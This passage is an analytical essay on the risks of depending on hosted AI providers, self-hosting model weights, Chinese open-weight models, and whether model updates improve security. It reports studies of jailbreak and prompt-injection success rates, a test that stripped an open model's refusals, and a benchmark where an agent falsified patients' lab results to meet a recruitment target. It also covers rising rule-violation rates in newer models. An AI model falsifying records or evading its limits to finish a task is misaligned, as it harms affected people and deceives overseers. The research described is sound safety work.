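Outside evaluators could in principle judge providers' security on buyers' behalf. But Anderson's experience with security certificates was discouraging, because vendors chose and paid the evaluators, which gave them a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson also noticed that managers often buy products they know to be inferior from big-name suppliers, since nobody gets fired for that choice. If AI buyers behave the same way, the largest providers will gain customers for reasons unrelated to their security.

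Anderson used a related argument to explain why software companies release unfinished products. When each new user makes a product more valuable to the others, the first company to grow large may win the whole market, so it is rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". The argument was about platforms like Windows, whose users attracted developers, whose software then attracted more users. A rented model may depend less on such effects, so it would take separate evidence to show that AI providers release models too early for the same reason.

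### How often the services fail

Wu's registry covers 30 providers and lists 5,868 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. It draws on status pages, companies' own reports, archived pages and news, with duplicates merged. Among disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours, Anthropic had 303, which averaged 2.8 hours and totaled 838, while OpenAI had 175, which averaged 5.1 hours and totaled 887.

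This comes to a little over 5% of the period for each company, ten times the figure in the example of the 100 firms. But an incident on a status page often means only that some requests failed or one tool malfunctioned, so the share of requests that failed must have been much lower than 5%.

Customers will have noticed several incidents in autumn 2026. The table draws on Faisal's report, eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, NoCrash's *OpenAI outage on October 7, 2026* (2026), and two pages from the AI service tracker IsAIDownNow, *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) and *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026).

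| Date in 2026 | What failed | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Grok, with overlapping trouble at ChatGPT, Codex and Claude | 3 h 37 min for Grok |
| 7 October | OpenAI | About 6 h |
| 21 November | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, up to 75% of requests | 3 h 31 min |
| 23 November | Claude applications and API, across many models at once | 1 h 18 min |
| 25 November | ChatGPT and Codex, for some users | 4 h 24 min |

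The 23 November incident affected Claude models from the small Haiku to the most capable, Mythos, so a developer who had planned to fall back from one Claude model to another may have found both failing. NoCrash, which sells tools for automated workflows, says that these workflows often fail silently and that the owner first learns of the failure when a customer asks where a report is.

The overlapping outages on 3 September resemble the correlated failure that critics of concentration fear, because they hit competitors at the same time, but coincidence is also a reasonable explanation. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30, but that nobody has established a shared cloud or network failure. If Anthropic and OpenAI each have some disruption 5% of the time and fail independently, their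 disruptions would overlap by chance for roughly 22 hours a year. A third company failing within minutes is less likely to be chance, so a hidden common cause remains possible.

Providers share suppliers. Among the disruptions for which Wu found a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud company further up the supply chain, 20% from changes the provider itself had made, and 19% from overloading. Only a small minority of reports gave a cause, and companies may be more willing to name one when somebody else is at fault.

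It is harder to tell whether reliability is getting worse. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Ookla, which collects user complaints through its Downdetector site, counted the days on which an AI service drew more than ten times its median number of complaints. Across four services, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Claude had drawn almost no complaints in early 2025, so some of the increase probably comes from it having many more users.

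The damage from an outage depends on which part of the customer's work uses the model. Wu studied automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can see when a trader releases new software and when that software trades. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%), and it was at 66% two days later. Programs already in use kept running as normal. They have to react within milliseconds, so they don't call hosted models, which take seconds to respond.

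Wu also cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that customer-support staff with several months' experience of an AI assistant kept their faster pace when it went down. So outages delay people who use a model to build things but may barely affect people who have learned from it. A product that calls the model for every answer, like the insurer's claims assistant, cannot answer while the model is down.

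### What regulators and governments fear

Financial regulators worry that many firms relying on the same AI provider could fail at once. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, has identified concentration among outside suppliers of models and infrastructure as one way AI could cause a systemic problem. Parliament's Treasury Committee heard evidence that British firms rely too heavily on a few providers. The Bank's AI Consortium, set up in 2025, made concentration one of its main subjects. Supervisors have a role that individual firms can't fill, because a bank can ask its provider about reliability but can't see how many of its rivals would fail at the same time, or change that number through its own controls.

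Britain and the European Union already have rules for a similar problem, financial firms' dependence on cloud companies. Britain's Critical Third Parties regime lets regulators set requirements directly for suppliers that the Treasury designates. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also allows direct oversight of critical suppliers. It requires financial firms to plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important function. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, included dependence on outside suppliers among the vulnerabilities it linked to AI, and in 2025 it worked on ways to monitor that dependence.

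*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) separates failures that come from many applications sharing one model from failures in which several models go wrong together. A supervisor can reduce the first kind by limiting how much of an industry relies on one provider. Such a limit would do little about the second kind if capable models increasingly make the same mistakes. Regulators have so far warned of failures that could happen, and the outages of 2026 lasted hours.

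People outside the United States have a further worry, because most of the leading providers are American. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), who write from a German public research centre, warn in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that American companies may end a service or raise its price drastically. They also warn that a provider whose coding agent works on a researcher's computer can read the researcher's prompts and files and run commands there. They regard both risks as unavoidable with commercial services and want institutions to keep the ability to run models themselves, though they acknowledge that many of the leading models aren't available for that. The June halt, which followed an American order about foreign users, made the first risk more concrete.

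### Concentration and better defence

Geer and colleagues thought an attack could threaten a whole society either by hitting a unique and indispensable target, such as an emergency-call system, or by spreading uncontrollably through ordinary machines. They conceded, in the large providers' favor, that the unique targets are defensible, since everyone knows which they are and can concentrate people and money on them. A major AI provider is a target of this kind. It can afford security specialists that a small insurer can't, and the insurer's own servers might well be easier to break into. Those specialists are less help against the provider's own errors, such as the November maintenance.

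Reputation gives providers another reason to take care. By 2003 Microsoft had begun to delay products for security reasons, which Geer and colleagues read as an admission that security flaws now threatened the company more than late sales did. OpenAI published its explanation of the November outage the day it happened. But customers can punish only the failures they notice. They notice when ChatGPT stops working, but they may never learn that someone has read their stored prompts. The European banks in Anderson's account eventually reformed, after epidemics of fraud forced them to.

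A customer can also protect itself by using a second supplier, but this gives attackers new targets. LiteLLM, for example, is a tool that lets software reach many providers' models through one interface. A firm that adopts it to depend less on any one provider must then rely on the tool. Vyskočil and colleagues mention that in March 2026 attackers tampered with LiteLLM and tried to steal the keys that customers use to sign in to AI services.

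Using a second provider reduces the risk of outages but can increase the risk of leaks. If two independent providers are each down 0.5% of the time, a firm that can use either loses service only when both are down, which is 0.0025% of the time, or 13 minutes a year instead of 44 hours. But if the firm sends its data to both, a break-in at either one exposes it. If each provider has a 1% chance of a serious breach a year, the firm's risk rises from 1% to almost 2%. A standby provider that receives no data until the main one fails avoids most of this extra exposure, provided that the firm has tested the standby beforehand.

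## The case for customers holding the model weights

Instead of using a second provider as a standby, a customer can download an open-weight model or license a closed one for its own servers. It can then run the model without sending anything to the company that trained it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had good reason to run a model this way in July 2026, when AI agents broke into some of its internal systems and collected credentials.

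Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. It first tried hosted frontier models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own infrastructure. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no attacker data or stolen credentials left the company's systems. Hugging Face stressed that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised defenders to have a capable model of their own vetted and ready before an attack.

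### What the owner gains

A customer who holds a model's weights can run it for as long as they have the file and suitable hardware. The provider cannot retire it, so an insurer that tests a claims assistant in 2026 can still run the same model in 2030. No one can switch it off remotely, whether by mistake or on a government's order. Prompts go only to the customer's servers, so no provider holds a month of them that could be stolen. The model's behaviour stays fixed until the customer installs a new version or changes the software that runs it.

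Amodei disagrees with much of the security argument in the July open letter but accepts its claim that open weights give customers greater control. The letter that Microsoft published adds that customers who own a model can keep the knowledge they build into it. A firm that fine-tunes downloaded weights keeps the resulting model, whereas OpenAI's customers lose their fine-tuned models when OpenAI retires the base model.

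Zhou and colleagues identify five trust boundaries in a hosted service, points where parties with no reason to trust each other meet. Running the model on the customer's own servers removes two of them. The customer no longer has to trust the provider about which model answered, because it can check its model file's digital fingerprint against the one the developer published. It also no longer shares chips and caches with other customers. But hidden instructions in a document, such as a claimant's letter, can mislead the model as easily as they could a hosted one, and the customer's staff can still misuse it. The customer also becomes responsible for the fifth boundary, with the suppliers of data, weights and software, which was previously mainly the provider's concern.

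Ownership can also protect people who depend on many firms at once. Suppose each of the 100 firms in the earlier outage example runs its own server, which is down for 88 hours a year, twice as long as a hosted model. If the servers fail independently, at least ten firms are down at the same time for about 2.4 seconds a year, compared with 44 hours if all of them share one provider. A firm that runs its own model may therefore have more downtime, even though the public is better protected from a general outage.

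### What licences and private deployments hand over

To use a model's weights, a company needs legal permission as well as the file. According to Forkast, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. The investor Tunguz (2026) notes that the American company Thinking Machines released its Inkling model under Apache 2.0. Both are standard software licences that allow commercial use, modification and redistribution, and neither restricts what the model may be used for. The MIT licence has no termination clause. Apache 2.0 makes its copyright permission irrevocable, though a user who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent loses the patent licence. Under both licences the work is provided "as is", so the developer doesn't have to fix flaws or provide support.

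Other licences reserve more rights for the developer. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 bans a list of uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the weights. The weights would still work, but a law-abiding company would have to stop using them. New Chinese licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026). IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that a business can keep using a model it has already downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. The business may lose access to those newer versions.

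A private deployment of a closed model usually gives the customer less than the name suggests. The customer may control the environment in which the weights run or only audit it. An insurer that only audits the environment has to rely on inspections of servers that someone else runs, while one that controls it can keep claimants' letters inside its own network and perhaps decide when to install an update.

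In either case, the insurer does not necessarily get a copy of the weights that it can read, alter or keep. Weights are among a provider's most valuable assets, so the provider has a strong reason to encrypt them or to run the model on chips that keep them hidden. The contract may also require the insurer to renew a licence key or return the software when the term ends. A private deployment therefore protects mainly against leaks. Protection from retirement or withdrawal depends on the contract, and a customer who wants it should ask whether the model will keep running without the provider's cooperation.

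### What the owner takes on

The weights of a frontier-sized model need a lot of memory. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 384 for processing requests. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and at the same precision wouldn't fit on two such servers.

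If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month. The team in the earlier price comparison pays $800 a month for 240 million tokens from a good hosted model. It would have to use more than five billion tokens a month for the server to be cheaper, even without counting the cost of staff and a spare server. Most small firms would do better to rent an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. Tunguz calculated in July that the median open-weight frontier model cost about 15% less per token than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less. The hosting company sees the prompts and can drop the model, but the customer can take the same weights to another host.

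The owner also has to secure the software around the model. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,859 applications on Hugging Face. They used 8,862 software libraries, directly or through other libraries, and the study found 1,229 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. An application for summarising news articles depended on more than 20 libraries, many with critical flaws. The sample includes hobby projects that nobody maintains, so a bank's system is probably more secure, but the bank would still need people to follow security notices and install patches.

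The people who patch the software around a self-hosted model have less time to do it than they used to. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. If an attacker tampers with the gateway in front of a self-hosted model, that model is no safer than a rented one.

The owner has to find new model versions, test them against its own prompts and tools, and repeat any fine-tuning. It has no deadline and can run the old and new versions side by side for as long as it likes, which is an advantage over having to switch within a provider's notice period. But a firm that is short of staff may leave the old version in place.

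When a customer hosts the model itself, no provider watches for stolen accounts or suspicious patterns across thousands of customers. The customer has to keep its own logs, decide who may use the model and filter dangerous requests. A hospital with 50 authorised users may find this easy because it knows them all. A company that offers the model to the public takes on much of a provider's work, but it cannot see attacks on other customers as a provider can.

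### Where the weights came from

Checking a model's origin is harder than checking a library's. Software projects usually list the libraries they need in a standard file, whereas Ma and colleagues had to rely largely on what uploaders wrote about their models. Only 2,008 of the applications they examined stated which models they used. Among models, 42.8% depended on other models. Someone may fine-tune a model and upload it under a new name, and another developer may then fine-tune the result. Any fault in the original can carry over to every later version.

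Some model files can also run harmful code when a user opens them. Ma and colleagues cite malicious models that passed public repositories' security scans. A customer can avoid most of this danger by downloading from the original developer, choosing a file format that holds only numbers, and checking the file's fingerprint. The fingerprint proves that the file is the one the developer released, but it can't show what the developer trained the model to do.

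### Why nobody can recall released weights

A downloaded model can run without contacting its developer, so the developer can't disable it. Users can copy the file, alter it and pass it on. If the developer discovers a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but copies of the old one remain.

The same control lets people retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, for far less than it cost to train. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports a test that cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer. For now, a customer should assume that a downloaded model's refusals can be removed, and check that the copy it installs still has them.

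Ownership also brings back part of the Windows problem. An attacker can download the same model the victim uses and test attacks on it in private for as long as necessary. If an input works, no central provider can block it on every copy.

### Chinese weights in American companies

Many of the practical options among open-weight models are Chinese. On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published an investigation of American firms that use these models. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

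A House report examined three companies that run Chinese AI models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One version handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned of Composer's Chinese base only after an outside developer identified it (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer.

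The chairmen compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models are worse in one respect, because a company can rename a model and put it inside other products without disclosing its origin. They also warn that China subsidises its developers to create dependence and may later raise prices or restrict access.

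The comparison with Huawei is weaker when customers hold the weights than when they use a hosted service. A customer who uses a Chinese company's website or API sends it prompts and relies on it for every answer. The committees themselves accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. However, the effects of a model's training remain wherever it runs.

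| | Chinese-hosted service | Chinese weights on the customer's own US server | American closed model by API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the prompts | Chinese provider | Customer | American provider |
| Who can change or stop the model from a distance | Chinese provider | Nobody | American provider |
| Whether faults from training remain | Yes | Yes, unless the customer finds and corrects them | Yes, unless the provider finds and corrects them |
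| Who can repair the model for everyone | Chinese provider | Nobody | American provider |

The best evidence of a risk in the weights comes from independent researchers, cited by the chairmen, who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A developer might never see this in ordinary tests, and hosting the models in America wouldn't prevent it. But the finding doesn't show that anyone planted the behaviour. It might be a side effect of training the models to avoid certain subjects.

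Some of the other evidence shows little about danger to customers. The committees found that Chinese military tenders called for DeepSeek and other models that American companies also use, but armies use plenty of ordinary software. One of these projects required the models to run on a network cut off from the internet, a task well suited to downloadable weights. DoorDash's answers only partly support the warning about dependence. The company said that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately.

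The chairmen made 12 recommendations, including an American programme to develop open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and a standard for recording where models come from. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would have shown Cursor's customers what they were using. They would bar Chinese-developed models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver for the federal ban.

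Airbnb declined to comment to CNBC, and Cursor and DoorDash didn't respond. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", but Constantin reports no decision or timetable. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, welcomed the report. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports his prediction that companies would otherwise ignore security in pursuit of lower costs.

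In July, nearly 200 American startups warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, 2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban, arguing that criminals who misuse these models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. In August, Chinese industry experts called US lawmakers' investigation into DoorDash's use of Chinese AI politically motivated and warned of higher costs for American companies and consumers (Global Times, *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

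The chairmen's proposals are narrower than the general ban the startups feared, and the case for them is strongest in critical infrastructure, where a hidden fault could do the most harm. A standard for recording origins would also help customers of American models. But Anysphere's plans show that holding the weights doesn't protect a company from political pressure to stop using them.

### How far open models lag

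Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its general capability index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for cybersecurity. Epoch put it at six to seven months in October, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven in August, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

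The House chairmen say that open models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite a Zhipu model that matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete attacks about five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. That gap is only a month or two shorter than Epoch's average, so the two findings are compatible.

Measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones in months can make the difference in quality look smaller than it is. Researchers calculate the lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so a customer who chose GLM-5.2 over it in June gave up nine points on the index.

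How much a customer loses by using a less capable model depends on the work. Airbnb may lose almost nothing when a slightly older model summarises a support call, and GLM-5.2 was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation. A firm that wants AI to find flaws in its own software loses more, because an attacker with a better model may find flaws that the firm's model missed.

The lag also grows while the owner keeps the same version. A model four months behind when installed will be sixteen months behind a year later, so a firm that values fixed behaviour may still have to replace the model fairly often to keep up with attackers.

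## Do model updates make deployed systems safer?

Replacing a model to keep up with attackers helps only if the new model is harder to attack. Tests from 2026 gave mixed results. Newer models wrote more secure code than their predecessors, and some resisted prompt injection far better. But one new version of a leading model was vulnerable to attacks that the previous version had almost always resisted, and several other updates improved some kinds of behaviour while making others worse.

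### What an update can change

A model update can change the security of a deployed system even if the customer changes nothing else. An insurer's claims assistant might start helping with a fraud it used to refuse, or stop discussing a suspicious fire with a legitimate investigator. Instructions hidden in a claimant's letter might be more or less likely to fool it. It might issue a payment where the old model would have asked first. A change in the format of its answers could also bypass a safeguard. If the insurer's software holds any answer containing "Decision: approve" for human review, but the new model writes "I would approve this claim", the answer will go through without review.

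The insurer has probably also fitted its instructions to the old model's behavior. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured the effect of changing only the model in a system that judges whether documents are relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 misjudged 6.7% of the cases that Llama 3 had judged correctly. With another set, updates caused much larger losses in nearly all of the six model families.

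A customer who requests a fixed snapshot decides when to make such a change and can test it first. With an alias, the change can happen overnight, and the customer may learn of it from a complaint.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to this kind of drift in 2023, when they compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven types of task. They found both improvements and declines, as Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) recount in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study showed a change in behaviour, which many readers had mistaken for a loss of ability. For example, the June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted this as a failure because the code wouldn't run as written. The criticism was fair, but the change would still have broken any customer's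 product that ran the code directly.

### Where newer models have improved

Code provides the broadest evidence of steady progress. Santos de Moura and colleagues gave 32 models from seven families 119 programming tasks, 100 times each, and tested whether the resulting programs worked and withstood attack. In every family, the newest model wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest. But every family still produced some code that worked but was not secure, and the newest proprietary models did worse than their predecessors on some memory and arithmetic errors. Companies that use AI to write software have therefore usually benefited from upgrading, but a new model may introduce types of flaws that the old one avoided.

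Resistance to prompt injection has also improved, at least in Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 tries had a 6.5% chance of success against Fable 5 and a 1.0% chance against Fable 5.1. When Anthropic tested browser agents without their usual safeguards, the attack success rate was 6.0% for Fable 5 and 2.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5, part of its cheaper line, resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably, though it also refuses more legitimate ones.

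Fable 5.1's users don't get the full benefit of the update, because Anthropic's safeguards send some of their requests to the older Opus 4.8. In Gray Swan's test on coding agents, a strong automated attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 87% against Fable 5. Anthropic's injection detectors cut these rates to 13% and 34%. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, and in the test without detectors, every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but these may have been easier requests, because the safeguards determined which model answered each one.

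*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, argues that users should be able to let such a request fail, or at least send it to the newer Opus 5. Letting it fail would stop these attacks but would also interrupt some legitimate work. Sending it to Opus 5 seems less effective, since some attacks in the same test succeeded against that model.

Tests of several companies' models give more mixed results. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of cases and against the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6%. But the rate for the small GPT-5-Nano was only 8.4%, and across all the models tested, newer or more capable ones weren't consistently more resistant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 271,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Success rates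 ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its capability. So a newer model seems to resist injection better when its developer has worked on that problem, and a customer can't tell from the version number whether the developer has done so.

### A point release that lost ground

Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 against jailbreaks in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 first and added Fable 5.1 some months later. An uncensored open-weight model generated the attacks from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Five AI models from different companies judged each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful.

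The attacking model used two kinds of attack on all three models. It either revised its request over several steps in response to their answers or made a single persuasive request. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, and its last three rows combine both kinds of attack.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Repeated revision | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
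| Single persuasive request | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Criminal and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |

Attempts to elicit harmful responses succeeded less than half as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1's overall rate was higher than Opus 4.8's. Fable 5.1 was still much safer than Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity and about as safe as Fable 5 on child safety, but it was the weakest of the three on criminal and economic harm. Requests for psychological manipulation succeeded against it in 45.6% of attempts.

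Part of the difference comes from how often the models answered. Fable 5 answered 56% of these prompts, and Fable 5.1 answered 76%. Among the prompts each model answered, repeated revision succeeded at similar rates, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Single persuasive requests still succeeded far more often against Fable 5.1 (9.5%) than against Fable 5 (0.7%). Fable 5.1's higher answer rate therefore explains much of the increase for repeated revision but very little of the increase for single requests.

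Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so a better attacker could account for some of the increase. But it would be odd for a better attacker to make one kind of attack 18 times as successful and the other less than twice as successful. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. Franco also tested the models without the instructions, filters and monitoring that protect many real products.

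Anthropic's own results also show a decline, though a smaller one. When Anthropic sent harmful requests through the API with no accompanying instructions, the share of safe answers fell from 96.9% for Fable 5 to 94.7% for Fable 5.1. Reviewers also noticed that the new model was somewhat more likely to accept a framing that made a harmful request look legitimate. The decline was larger in some longer conversations. In those about biological weapons, the share of safe responses through the API fell from 94% to 73%, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

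In Anthropic's own chat app, the rate of safe answers to single requests stayed at 99.5% because the app adds its own safety instructions. The update would have reduced safety more for a developer who relied on Fable 5's refusals and added no such instructions than for a person using the app.

Whether Fable 5.1 was safer than Fable 5 therefore depended on how the customer used it. A company whose agent reads e-mail from strangers mainly needs to worry about prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes the model act against its user, and Fable 5.1 was better at resisting that. A company that offers a public chatbot also needs to worry about jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, and Fable 5.1 was probably worse at resisting those.

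### Four generations of Gemma

Robustness also rose and fell across four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to build a varied collection of attacks against each model. The share of attacks that produced harmful answers was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4.

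Mitra ran the search only three times per model. All three runs against Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but with so few runs, two equally robust models would show a complete separation like this 10% of the time by chance. Mitra therefore treats the pattern as suggestive rather than statistically significant. The models also differ in size, from 7 to 31 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 was the first that could process images, so the study can't identify what caused the setback. A small AI model judged which answers were harmful, and a larger one agreed with only 74% of the harmful verdicts that Mitra rechecked.

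The types of weakness also changed. Attacks involving cybercrime succeeded 83% of the time against Gemma 3 and 2% against Gemma 4. Attacks involving misinformation succeeded 17% of the time against Gemma 2, 80% against Gemma 3, and still 53% against Gemma 4, the safest generation overall.

When Mitra replayed the attacks from one model generation on another, only between 1.4% and 7.9% of them produced harmful answers. An update may therefore make much of an attacker's existing collection useless, which is a real if temporary benefit. Most successful attacks in Franco's study needed only one or two steps, so an attacker could build a new collection quickly. A customer who tests a new model only with old attacks will also probably overestimate its safety.

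Prompt injections may transfer between models more easily than Mitra's jailbreaks. In the public competition, attacks that had worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on more robust ones. The competition involved different companies' models, while Mitra compared generations of one family, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Customers would benefit from including in their tests some attacks that have worked on a robust model.

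### When nobody is attacking

A model can also break rules to finish a job. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave models 40 tasks, each with a target that was hard or impossible to reach honestly. In one, an agent had to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial when only 30 were eligible. MiniMax-M2.7 changed the laboratory results of the other 25 patients on file to make them appear eligible.

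Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors. The rate of serious violations fell in five cases and rose in four, but most of the changes were small enough to be chance. The two clear changes were both increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Three of the models whose rates fell, from the GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro families, also committed clearly less severe violations than their predecessors. The percentages don't predict how often an agent would misbehave in a hospital, because AI models judged the results and the tasks were deliberately tempting. But the results show that a customer can't assume a new model will stay within the same limits as the old one, which matters most when the model can change records or spend money.

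### How a better total can hide new weaknesses

Suppose a customer runs 1,000 security tests. The old model fails 20 and the new one fails 15, a modest improvement in the total, but 10 of the new model's failures are on tests the old model passed.

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 970 | 10 | 980 |
| Old model fails | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 985 | 15 | 1,000 |

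The update fixed 15 of the 20 old weaknesses and introduced 10 new ones. A customer that had already built filters for all 20 had no unprotected failures among these tests before the update, but has 10 after it. A customer with no filters may still be better off, as long as the new failures aren't more serious than the old ones.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such new failures negative flips. They define the negative flip rate as

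NFR = Pr[new model wrong | old model right]

In the example, this is 10 ÷ 980, or about 1%. A customer can calculate it only by keeping the result of every test, because the totals of 20 and 15 would be the same even if all 15 failures were old ones.

The totals also give the customer little evidence that the new model would do better on another 1,000 tests of the same kind. The two models differ on 25 tests, and the new model does better on 15 and worse on 10. If each difference were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time.

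Sheng and Lu studied real updates between small open-weight models, using ordinary questions, mathematics and programming tasks. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved 43 to 125, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions. They also looked for warning signs that an answer had flipped, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two models' probabilities. No sign worked best for every task and update. Many of the signs also require access to a model's internal workings. Customers of closed models don't have that access, so they have to run the tests.

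### Pinning a snapshot or following an alias

Customers can pin a model by requesting a fixed snapshot of it. Pinning gives them time to test a new version and lets them keep filters that already work. But they also keep the old model's weaknesses, and attackers can keep practising against the same target. A provider can fix its own filters for everyone at once, but if it trains a flaw out of the next version, pinned customers don't get the fix until they switch.

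Even when a customer pins a model snapshot, the provider may change its safety filters, and those filters may decide which requests go to a fallback model. The pin also lasts only until the provider retires the snapshot.

Customers who use a model alias get fixes sooner and don't have to switch versions themselves. But each change reaches their live products before they have tested it, and a new weakness can appear in thousands of products on the same day.

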